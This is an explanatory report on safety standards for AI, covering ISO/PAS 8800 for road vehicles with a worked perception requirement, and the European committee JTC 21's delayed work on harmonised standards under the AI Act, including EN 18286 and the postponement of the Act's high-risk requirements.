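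ISO provides a causal model that links root causes to errors and errors to dangerous behaviour. UL Solutions gives the example of an animal species missing from the training data because nobody specified that the data should include it. The omission causes no harm until such an animal stands in the road, which is the triggering condition. The network then fails to recognise the animal, and the car may hit it. The root cause is the incomplete specification, so a team that only changed the network's code would not fix it.

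Clause 10 gives examples of architectural measures that a team can choose from. Skoglund and colleagues worked through a common one, a simple conventional monitor that can override a learned component. Their case was a neural network that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery. The monitor uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to dangerous overheating, and engineers can develop it under ISO 26262. It misses some errors, such as an estimate that sticks at a plausible value, so preventing those still depends on the network. A comparable monitor for a pedestrian detector is much harder to build, because no similarly simple measurement shows whether someone is in the road.

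The clause on data is one of the longest, at sixteen pages, and goes furthest beyond the older standards. It sets out a lifecycle in which engineers specify, design, build, check and maintain a dataset, much as they would software. They also analyse how the dataset's shortcomings could cause harm. Abbaspour and colleagues stress that each safety requirement and the dataset requirements that support it must link to each other. An assessor can then ask which images support the requirement on pedestrians at dusk. In 2017, Salay and colleagues had already recommended written specifications for training data. ISO still does not specify how many wheelchair users the images should include, so the team has to choose a number and defend it.

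A related paper, *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), extends these guidelines into a fuller framework for datasets, including ways to verify and validate them. Both papers come from Qualcomm, which makes chips for driving systems, so at least one large supplier found the clause specific enough to build on.

Under clause 12, the team first verifies the trained model and the processing around it, then the complete AI system. It then checks in the vehicle that the requirements achieve their purpose. ISO distinguishes virtual from physical tests. Skoglund and colleagues suggest several methods suited to learned software, such as adding noise to the inputs or searching for inputs likely to make the model fail. Under clause 13, the team then analyses the errors it has found and those it can foresee, using methods such as fault trees.

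All of this goes into the assurance argument, which consists of claims, evidence for them and reasons why the evidence is enough. ISO treats the argument as work that runs through the system's whole life, as *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes, so a team cannot leave it until just before the launch. The example in Annex B also marks places where a team should justify its confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. For instance, a team might claim that its detector works at dusk and cite a test on 10,000 images. It would then have to explain why those images represent the streets where the car will drive. This makes weak reasoning easier to spot, but two assessors may still disagree on how much evidence is enough.

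Under clause 14, the manufacturer must collect field data after launch, evaluate new risks and respond to them. Abbaspour and colleagues read the clause as requiring fresh approval for any modified AI system before it returns to the road. On that reading, a retrained detector needs another approval, but the manufacturer still has to work out how many of its tests to repeat. The burden could be considerable, because Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, expect the interval between software changes to shrink from years to months or even weeks.

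### One perception requirement, step by step

The 2026 paper by Abbaspour and colleagues applies the method to a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways. A perception component decides whether the car is on such a road. The danger is that it misidentifies a similar road nearby as the motorway. The feature then offers to take over, and if the driver accepts, the car may leave its lane and hit something.

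The researchers rated this hazard's severity, exposure and controllability at 2 each. Under ISO 26262, a total of 6 means the hazard gets no integrity level and ordinary quality management is enough. The SOTIF standard still requires them to assess the remaining risk, because someone could get hurt and the driver might not be able to prevent it. They therefore start from a SOTIF requirement to use several kinds of sensing to keep the feature within its approved conditions, and derive more specific requirements from it.

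| Starting point | Derived requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Lose less than 1% accuracy when GPS is off by 5 metres, images are noisy, or there is light to moderate rain or fog |
| Reliability | Classify at least 99% of cases correctly by day and night, with no more than one false classification in ten hours |
| Fairness | Keep accuracy within 2% across urban, suburban and rural areas and on dry and wet roads |
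| Safety analysis | Compute a confidence score at least five times a second, and if it falls below 0.80, alert the driver and start slowing down within 100 milliseconds |
| Known weaknesses | Check the camera's calibration and the GPS every ten minutes |
| On-board measures | Combine GPS, camera and radar at least ten times a second, and adjust their weights if one drops out for more than 200 milliseconds |
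| Off-board measures | Update the map at least once every 24 hours |

The researchers chose the thresholds themselves and present the example as a proof of concept. The example is much more concrete than "keep the feature on approved roads". An engineer can test every row and work out what data it needs. The robustness row, for instance, requires recordings in rain and fog with known GPS errors.

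It also shows how easily a threshold can go wrong. If the component produces five scores a second and each counts as a classification, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The 99% limit would allow 1,800 errors in that time, while the other half of the requirement allows one. The team has to define what counts as a single classification before it can use either number.

The 0.80 threshold has a similar problem. It is useful only if the score is calibrated, meaning that the component is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.80. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* gives this property as an example of a safety requirement. A network that reports 0.80 but is right only half the time would let the feature continue when it should hand back control. Annex G of ISO's document covers calibration, but only as an example of a measure, so it is up to the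 team to turn it into a requirement.

Finally, the team compares the results with a target for the whole feature. The paper suggests a target of no more than one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 kilometres an hour, one false classification in ten hours is one per thousand kilometres, so the feature would meet its target only if at most one false classification in a thousand led to an undesired event. If tests show more, the team tightens the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, and tests again.

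### The missing step from car to component

Road tests alone can hardly confirm a target like that. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one event per million kilometres, a team would have to drive about three million kilometres without an event. Rarer and more serious events require proportionally longer distances.

A team can avoid much of this driving by testing components separately and calculating the risk of the whole. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW did this for its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. A sensor with *k* misses in *n* encounters gets an estimated failure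 probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss:

*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011

Testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as much data. But the calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, and fog that affects the camera and the lidar (a laser scanner) at once would make the true figure worse.

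Hazard and risk analysis are outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, and Werling and colleagues object that it assumes someone has already done this calculation and converted the acceptable risk for the car into error rates for the AI component. They found no adequate method for this in the older standards either, at least for cars at level 3 and above. The SOTIF standard suggests such a breakdown but is vague about how to do it. The problem is smaller at lower levels, because the driver can correct most errors and road tests can check a target such as one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours.

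The critics have their own framework to promote, but their criticism looks correct because ISO confirms the omissions in the document's introduction. In December 2024, ISO still had no answer for the assessor who wanted to know in 2021 how low a detector's miss rate must be at ASIL D.

ISO also limited the document's technical detail. The published scope is mainly machine learning, but the document "does not focus on the details of any specific AI methods", and ISO gives deep neural networks, which most pedestrian detectors use, as an example. Some material on them appears in the informative annexes, such as Annex F on how to identify software units within a neural network. Leaving the details out of the requirements should help the text last longer, but also make assessors rely more on their own judgement. In a comparison of the relevant standards, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of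 Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, but concludes that even together the standards do not fully cover the limitations of deep neural networks.

### The cross-industry documents

Factories, railways and chemical plants have the same difficulty with learned software. Their basic functional safety standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems in general. *AI at work* (2021) recorded that a joint ISO and IEC group was drafting a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, to extend that standard to AI. In March 2023 Simkin expected the report that spring, but it came out in 2024, at least six months late.

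The report covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions. AI can carry out the safety function itself, conventional safety functions can guard equipment that AI controls, or engineers can use AI to develop safety functions. ISO/PAS 8800 is narrower on the third, covering the tools engineers use to build AI models but giving no specific guidelines for software tools that themselves use AI.

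ISO/IEC TR 5469 also has a classification scheme. An engineer first assigns the AI one of six usage levels. At A1, the AI is part of a safety system and makes automated decisions. At D, it has no effect on the safety function because engineers have separated the two sufficiently. The engineer then assigns a technology class based on how far existing safety standards can deal with the technology. In class I, those standards are enough.

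*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) shows how much can depend on the usage level. The system predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation. Its designers placed it at level D because a separate shutdown system, built on conventional safety logic, protects the plant whatever the AI predicts, so they could rely on existing methods for reducing risk. A pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking has no such backup and would be near the other end of the scale.

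In 2021 the vehicle committee planned to build on this report, which was then unfinished. It eventually adapted the report's general framework on subjects such as testing and redundancy, but did not incorporate the usage levels and technology classes. A supplier that sells the same AI component to carmakers and factories therefore has to work with two schemes.

ISO and IEC are turning this technical report into a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can contain requirements. They proposed the series with the same scope as the report, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* reserves Part 2 for guidance. The work was unfinished in July 2026, and the hydrogen paper, dated October 2026, lists the specification as a committee draft. At least five years after work on the report began, the project had still published no requirements for other industries. Joyce and colleagues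 suggested in 2025 that aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers use ISO/PAS 8800 in the meantime, since little of its content applies only to cars.

### The revision

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, almost fourteen months after publishing it. The committee first considered splitting it into two parts that would also be publicly available specifications, then decided to make them full International Standards. ISO received a proposal for the second part as an International Standard on 3 March and recorded the earlier version as abandoned on 16 March.

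Both new projects entered the work programme on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. Its scope refers simply to "AI errors", whereas the 2024 scope listed output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The single broad term may be meant to avoid the old question of whether a network's mistake is a fault or a performance limit.

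Part 2 will contain general requirements that do not depend on the technology or application, according to ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*. Later parts can add detailed requirements for specific methods, such as machine learning. ISO could then revise the part on a fast-moving method without reopening the rest, but carmakers will probably wait longest for the requirements they need most, those for trained networks.

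On 2 June 2026, the working group started two advisory technical reports that may help sooner. ISO plans for one to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. The other, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, concerns the measurements that the 2024 text left largely to each company.

The new standards entered the programme two days after ISO's new time limits took effect, so the committee has until October 2029 to reach the approval stage, or October 2030 with the longest extension. The final ballot and publication would take about twelve more weeks, so the latest publication date would be the end of December 2030. ISO/PAS 8800 reaches its six-year limit on 13 December 2030. If the committee uses all the time it has, the document will expire about two weeks before its replacement is published.

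## The European request for AI standards and its missed deadlines, 2021 to September 2025

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, that June, three months before ISO registered the ISO/PAS 8800 project. The committee expected a request for standards to support the Act.

CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (16 March 2022) estimated that a European standard takes about three to five years to develop. The Act's provisional timetable implied that the standards had to be ready by the end of 2024, less than three years away. To save time, JTC 21 planned to take what it could from ISO and IEC, whose joint AI committee, SC 42, was already at work, and to write its own standards only for specifically European needs. It also considered workshop agreements, which take 12 to 18 months, but these are not European standards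 and so cannot become harmonised standards.

The Commission issued its request on 22 May 2023. The first deadline was April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable. That gave the committee 23 months, a year less than the shortest time in its business plan.

The Act was not final either. The Commission based the request on its 2021 proposal, which the Parliament and the member states were still changing. The EU did not publish the adopted text until 12 July 2024. The early request let the experts start before the law was finished, but they had the final wording for only about nine months before the deadline.

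### The ten subjects

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the 2023 request. It covers the same ten subjects and ties each to an article of the final Act. The last column of the table shows the main draft that JTC 21 was preparing for each subject.

| Subject | AI Act article | Main JTC 21 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | AI risk management |
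| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 | Dataset quality and governance; managing bias |
| Record keeping through logs | 12 | AI system logging |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 | Trustworthiness framework |
| Human oversight | 14 | Trustworthiness framework |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | Trustworthiness framework, with separate drafts on language and computer vision |
| Robustness | 15(4) | Trustworthiness framework |
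| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | Cybersecurity specifications |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 | Quality management system for regulatory purposes |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Conformity assessment framework |

Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own, so the Commission told the committee to cover it in the other standards, especially the one on quality management.

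The Commission wanted these standards to be both general and precise. They had to apply to every kind of high-risk system, from software that sorts job applicants to AI in medical devices. Where applicable, they also had to include "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods for checking that a system meets them. The Commission accepted that no standard could consider every use, and asked for at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from.

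The options had to reflect the "state of the art", which the Commission defined as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings, not necessarily the latest research. Adam Leon Smith, the editor of JTC 21's quality management draft, objected that the Commission was asking for standards in areas that had no state of the art. In those areas, the committee first had to agree on what good practice was.

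### Risk to people and risk to the organisation

Harmonised standards had previously dealt with product safety, such as whether a toy catches fire easily. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, the legal scholars Gornet and Maxwell point out that the AI Act is also meant to protect fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, noted that this required the standards bodies to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. For example, an engineer can measure how often hiring software wrongly rejects women and men, but someone must still decide how large a difference is acceptable.

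Existing international standards did not supply this. The clearest case is ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that ISO and IEC published on 18 December 2023. It looked like the obvious candidate for Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. In *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (January 2024), the law firm DLA Piper expected that CEN and CENELEC would adopt it and that it would become a harmonised standard.

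The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 of the AI Act mainly because the standard and the Act use "risk" differently. Under the Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. In ISO/IEC 42001, it means risk to the organisation, according to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025).

Suppose the company that sells hiring software finds that its product ranks people with employment gaps too low, which affects many mothers and people who have been ill. If its managers consider only the risk to the organisation, and expect to lose €50,000 from complaints, lost customers and lawsuits, they may accept that risk rather than spend €200,000 on a correction. Under the Act, they have to consider how many applicants would unfairly miss an interview and how seriously that would affect those applicants,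 and the money the company saves doesn't reduce that harm.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society. But each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company could follow the standard and still leave a risk that the EU AI Act would require it to reduce.

A second mismatch concerns what the standard applies to. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that ISO/IEC 42001 is about how an organisation works, while the Act is about products. This simplifies slightly, because Article 17 of the Act also covers an organisation's procedures, but their purpose is to make each high-risk system comply with the Act. They include a strategy for regulatory compliance, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. A company could run a management system under ISO/IEC 42001 without doing all of this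 for its hiring software.

*Bias baked in* (2025), a report on JTC 21 by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites an unnamed expert who sat on both JTC 21 and SC 42 as saying that large technology companies, mainly American, had pushed for ISO/IEC 42001. According to the report, the committee eventually agreed to write a separate standard, going through the text line by line, keeping to international standards where it could and departing from them where the Act required it.

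Drafting was under way by the end of August 2024, fifteen months after the request and eight months before the deadline. Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute caused a delay of more than a year. The dates are consistent with that, but the committee may have spent part of that time waiting for the final text of ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published seven months after the request. The European Commission was also still explaining its position in a webinar presentation dated 30 May 2024, *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards*, which compares existing standards with the Act.

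In May 2025, JTC 21 agreed to hold a ballot on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard after all. Adoption alone would not create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### Declining joint development with ISO and IEC

European and international committees can also develop a standard jointly. One committee leads the work on a single text, and the members of both vote on it. Experts who sit on both committees do the work once, and companies that sell worldwide have one standard to follow. JTC 21 was already working this way with SC 42 on several subjects, including system logging and the evaluation of language software, with the international committee leading.

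It refused to do so for risk management and trustworthiness, two of the most important standards for the Act. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported the decision in September 2024, giving only "the specificities of the European context" as the reason.

Judging by the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, those specificities were probably that the trustworthiness draft was to cover most of Articles 12 to 15 and that both drafts had to use the Act's meaning of risk. In a joint project, delegations from countries without such a law would have voted on how to put the Act's requirements into practice.

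The committee also needed binding requirements, but international AI standards often contain only recommendations. ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management, which JTC 21 had already adopted as a European standard, is guidance, so following it does not show that a company meets Article 9. The expert on both committees attributed the lack of requirements to lobbying by technology companies, since requirements cost them money. Hallensleben was milder, telling Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants preferred best practice to enforceable requirements.

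After the refusal, JTC 21 had to draft more from scratch. By May 2025, it had published eleven documents, eight of them taken from ISO and IEC. None had been written to answer the Commission's request in full, and the Commission had cited none of them for the AI Act. The committee had 23 months for a process that takes at least three years, and adopting ISO and IEC standards had been its main way to save time. This approach worked least well for the standards most important to the Act.

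### The February 2025 review

In early 2025 the committee sent the European Commission six working drafts, according to ETUC's February 2025 newsletter. They covered trustworthiness, risk management, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and quality management. The Commission later called its February review a "full-scale stock review" of all the draft harmonised standards, but the six did not include the drafts on conformity assessment and logging. The committee expected to send more drafts.

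About a dozen officials took part, from several units of the Commission's digital department and from the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service. They used a checklist that outside consultants normally apply to finished standards. Under its criteria, a standard should:

- agree with EU law, without interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably
- be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices
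- contain reproducible tests that show objectively whether a product complies
- set requirements for the product, not for the company's skills or resources

The last criterion is hard to apply to a quality management standard, which is largely about what a company does.

The officials found three main problems, one of which was the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission has not published the comments, but a clause requiring the hiring-software company only to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" would illustrate the problem, because it repeats Article 15 and gives an inspector nothing to test. A clause specifying which error rates the company must measure, on which groups of applicants, and how it must justify the limits would be much more useful, but also much harder for a committee to agree on.

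The second problem was how the standards fitted together. For example, hiring software that works badly for older applicants involves risk management, data and accuracy. If three working groups each write their own test for this flaw, a company may face conflicting instructions, and if each group leaves it to the others, the standards leave part of the Act uncovered. The third problem was the structure and scope of the individual standards.

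These problems were basic, and the review found them only two months before a deadline. The review probably saved time, since the committee could correct the drafts before the public enquiry instead of after the Commission had refused to cite them. But correcting the scope of a standard can mean rewriting large parts of it.

National bodies had already sent the committee more than 2,000 comments on the first trustworthiness draft, and experts were meeting every week to deal with them. The group drafting the risk management standard had also lost its leader, Renaud di Francesco, who died at the end of 2024.

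### Who sat on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of the experts on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the committee's secretariat for a list and got no answer, so it searched online, mostly on LinkedIn, for people who mentioned the committee, and found 143.

Of these experts, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, 13 came from civil society, and 29 had other affiliations. Nearly a quarter of the corporate experts worked for American companies, including four each at Microsoft and IBM, and another four worked for Huawei.

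The count missed more than a quarter of the experts, since the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 had registered. Consultants may well be overrepresented among those it found, because they can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee and so have more reason than civil servants to declare their membership, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias.

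JTC 21 collected its own figures a few months later, when its task group on inclusiveness sent the experts a questionnaire on 14 March 2025. The Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half, though in January it had acknowledged that industry was still in the majority. The new count may conflict less with Corporate Europe Observatory's than it seems to, since "independents" could include consultants whom the Observatory grouped with business. Outsiders cannot check this because the results are on an internal platform.

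Participant numbers are a poor guide to influence. National delegations cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several national committees. One expert described a meeting in which people from seven countries made very similar points and all turned out to have the same manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation's leader must present the position its national committee has agreed. The European organisations for consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment can speak but not vote.

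Small-business, union and consumer groups did have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, led the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC led the task group on inclusiveness, and consumer experts sat in every working group. Hallensleben acknowledged that large corporations usually had more resources, even when non-profit groups mobilised everything they could.

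Some interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing the European work to keep standard-setting at ISO. Corporate Europe Observatory offers no direct evidence of this. A company that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 had an ordinary commercial reason to want Europe to accept it, and arguing for it could delay the work even if the company didn't intend to.

### Two missed deadlines

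CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays" to the Commission in September 2024. The Commission responded by preparing an amended request, the *Draft standardisation request* (2025), dated 14 January. In their answer, the standards bodies insisted on enough time to do the work.

The delay became widely known in April 2025, the month of the first deadline. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, a Euronews article (Kroet, 2025), quoted CEN-CENELEC as saying that the work would "extend into 2026". The extra time would allow the standards to reflect the state of the art and win consensus among European stakeholders. Editing, the Commission's assessment, consultation and votes would follow drafting and take up much of 2025 and, for some documents, part of 2026. CEN-CENELEC also said it was taking "extraordinary measures" to shorten the process.

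Later that month the Commission played down the consequences. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet (*EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*) that the standards "are not mandatory" and that companies could still develop high-risk systems without them. He said the Commission might, if necessary, offer "temporary alternative solutions" as guidance. Companies still had good reason to worry about the delay, because he also said that standards would make compliance much easier.

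More than 160 people attended the committee's plenary meeting in Stavanger, Norway, in May, where Commission officials stressed that the work was urgent. ETUC's June 2025 newsletter recorded how far each draft had got.

| Draft | State in May and June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Committee draft out to ballot |
| Risk management | Committee draft out to ballot |
| System logging | Ballot in progress |
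| Cybersecurity | Resolving comments; public enquiry expected in July |
| Trustworthiness framework | Committee draft; decision due on whether to split it |
| Language software | Ballot planned for June or July |
| Datasets, and bias | Ballots planned for August |
| Conformity assessment | Ballot expected by September |
| Computer vision | Working draft planned for September |

None of the drafts that JTC 21 was writing on its own had yet reached public enquiry. On 23 June 2025 the Commission nevertheless adopted the amended request with a deadline of 31 August, ten weeks away.

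No draft could have met the deadline under the normal rules. An enquiry that opened on the day of the decision would have closed on 15 September, after the deadline. The enquiry would have had to open in late February to leave the full 27 weeks for enquiry, editing, translation and the formal vote. The Commission also gave the standards bodies two months to update their work programme, so they could submit the new plan about a week before the work was due.

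The Commission justified a new deadline by calling the subjects "technically complex and novel", but did not explain why it chose August. Euronews had already reported that date in April, so the Commission may have kept it while the amended request went through consultation and approval. The request remains valid until 28 February 2027, which suggests the Commission expected the work to continue well past the deadline.

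Even the committee's secretariat seems to have been unsure of the new deadline. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), which contains the secretariat's presentation to national officials on 23 September, gives it as August 2026. The decision set it for August 2025, and the committee had already missed it when the secretariat gave the presentation.

The secretariat now expected the first mature drafts to be ready for public consultation in the last quarter of 2025 and the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The Act's high-risk requirements were due to start applying in August 2026, so companies might have had to comply before any of the standards existed. In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development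 of Standards*, 2025).

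## Shortened procedures, a first standard and a postponed law, October 2025 to December 2026

In October 2025, after missing two deadlines, CEN and CENELEC set a new target of making the key AI standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Most of the drafts had little chance of meeting it under the ordinary rules, so CEN and CENELEC's technical boards changed the rules for JTC 21.

### The October 2025 measures

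According to ETUC's November 2025 newsletter, the boards began on 30 September by postponing the registration of any proposal not directly linked to the Commission's request, even though they accepted that some proposals met a market need. A working group can take up such a proposal only after dealing with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. The pause did not affect projects already under way. One of these, a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists that the Commission had not requested, was published by July 2026. Only one of the requested standards had been published by then.

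The boards made two larger changes at a joint meeting on 14–16 October. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups, which normally write the texts, receive the finished drafts "for information and final comments", as CEN-CENELEC put it.

The boards also decided that if a draft passes its enquiry vote, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without a formal vote. The existing rules already allowed this, but only if the committee accepted no technical changes after the enquiry. The October decision makes that condition easy to meet, because the committee leaves the enquiry comments for the next edition, which it starts work on immediately after publication.

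Suppose a national body notices during the enquiry that a test in the dataset standard works badly for small groups, such as applicants with a rare disability. Under the ordinary procedure, the committee has to respond to the comment and can correct the test before the final vote. Under the October measures, the test stays in the published standard, and companies can use it until the next edition replaces it. A national body that thinks the flaw is serious can only vote against the whole draft. Experts who want corrections therefore have a reason to oppose drafts they would otherwise approve with comments, and the shortcut fails if enough countries vote against a draft.

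ETUC reported that some experts in the working groups had "expressed concerns" about the decisions, but did not say what the concerns were. The committee's chair and the leaders of the groups and projects prepared an implementation plan to take the concerns into account. The experts had at least one obvious reason to object, since people who had spent years negotiating a text could now only comment on another group's version of it.

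CEN-CENELEC defended the package as an "exceptional and temporary measure" that met an urgent demand. It pointed out that the working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry, which would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. That defence is reasonable for each change separately, but weaker for a draft that goes through both, because a small group writes the text and the committee then postpones the public's comments on it.

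The European Commission supported the measures. According to ETUC's December 2025 newsletter, Commission officials at JTC 21's November meeting in Copenhagen attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. They also confirmed that the Commission would assess every requested standard before its enquiry. The assessment has to come first if the text can't change after the enquiry, and it can be demanding. The Commission had just reviewed the cybersecurity draft and asked for so many improvements that the drafting team was rewriting it.

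In Copenhagen, the committee adopted a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. A smaller drafting group could use scarce experts more efficiently, but it didn't increase their number. The same newsletter noted that the group working on datasets needed more contributions.

### EN 18286 and the question of the shortcut

EN 18286, on quality management, was the standard furthest ahead. Its working group had unanimously agreed on the draft on 14 October, the day the boards' meeting began.

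| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Enquiry opens, seven weeks later than planned |
| 22 January 2026 | Enquiry closes after the standard 12 weeks |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal vote closes |
| By 24 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | Citation gives the standard legal effect |

Sources differ on when CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval to June, while Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks technology regulation, gives 12 July. Both dates may be right, because ratification is a separate step after the members' vote and may have taken place on 12 July. The standard was on sale by 24 July, when BSI, the British standards body, announced it in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026).

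EN 18286 almost certainly did not take the shortcut. The catalogue of the standards retailer iTeh records that a formal approval vote, which the shortcut omits, closed on 11 June. The text also changed after the enquiry. The draft's scope covered the "improvement" of a quality management system and did not mention high-risk systems. The published scope omits that word and describes the standard as primarily for organisations that supply high-risk AI systems. Under the shortcut, the committee would have published the enquiry text and left such changes for the next edition.

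The formal vote lasts eight weeks, so it must have opened around 16 April, twelve weeks after the enquiry closed. Editing and translation normally take seven of those weeks, which would have left the committee about five to deal with the comments. The vote closed 20 weeks after the enquiry did, and the shortcut would have saved 13 to 20 of those weeks, depending on how much editing and translation the text still needed.

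Even by the full route, the standard came out before 31 January 2027, the expected publication date in iTeh's entry for the draft when the enquiry opened. The Commission then took less than three months to check the published text and cite it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The citation came almost 41 months after the Commission's first request.

### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management systems. The October 2025 draft defines quality as the "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". This is narrower than in ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, where quality also includes what customers want. Under the draft's definition, hiring software that discriminates against applicants would be of poor quality even if employers liked it.

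The company that sells such software would start by listing the legal requirements that apply to it and deciding which of its AI systems the quality system covers. It would then write a compliance strategy, which has to cover the Act's technical requirements, data management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Further clauses cover managers' responsibilities, staff competence, design, testing, suppliers and changes to the product.

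The draft uses the Act's concept of risk, the point on which the Commission had rejected ISO/IEC 42001. The company judges how severe a harm is by considering how many people it affects, whether it can be undone, and whether those people are under 18 or otherwise especially exposed. The draft does not require a numerical score, so two companies could assess the same flaw differently.

If monitoring shows that the software ranks people with employment gaps too low, the company has to treat this as a failure to meet requirements and remove the cause, and it may also have to report the problem. The draft repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a case can count even if nobody is physically injured.

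Retraining the model to correct the problem does not automatically trigger a new assessment. The draft uses the Act's definition of a "substantial modification": a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A company that expects to retrain every month can therefore plan for this in its initial assessment.

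The main limitation of EN 18286 is that it organises compliance with the Act's technical articles without providing the technical content. For each requirement, the company chooses whether to show that it complies by using a cited harmonised standard, a common specification (a substitute that the Commission may write), another standard or its own method. In October 2026 there was no cited standard for any of Articles 9 to 15. The hiring-software company could use EN 18286 to set up a procedure for checking its training data under Article 10, but it still had to work out which checks would satisfy the Act.

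The draft also takes its definitions of harm, risk and severity from prEN 18228, the risk management standard, which was then a working draft. ("prEN" marks a European standard that is not yet final.) JTC 21 was still working on prEN 18228 when EN 18286 came out, so the committee may have to revise EN 18286 if those definitions change.

EN 18286 has little effect for now, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says it "changes everything". The standard gives companies a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which they did not yet have to follow when the Commission cited the standard. The EU had already postponed that article along with the rest of the high-risk requirements.

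### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, during JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen, as part of a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed to make their start date depend instead on when standards and other support became available.

Under the proposal, the Commission would have decided when enough support was available. The requirements would then have applied to the Act's listed uses, such as hiring, after six months, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, after twelve months. The proposal also set final dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, in case the decision came late or not at all.

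The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a compromise in May 2026. It replaced the link to standards with fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These are the proposal's final dates, so companies get the longest delay the Commission had suggested. The requirements will start then whether or not the standards exist.

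| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

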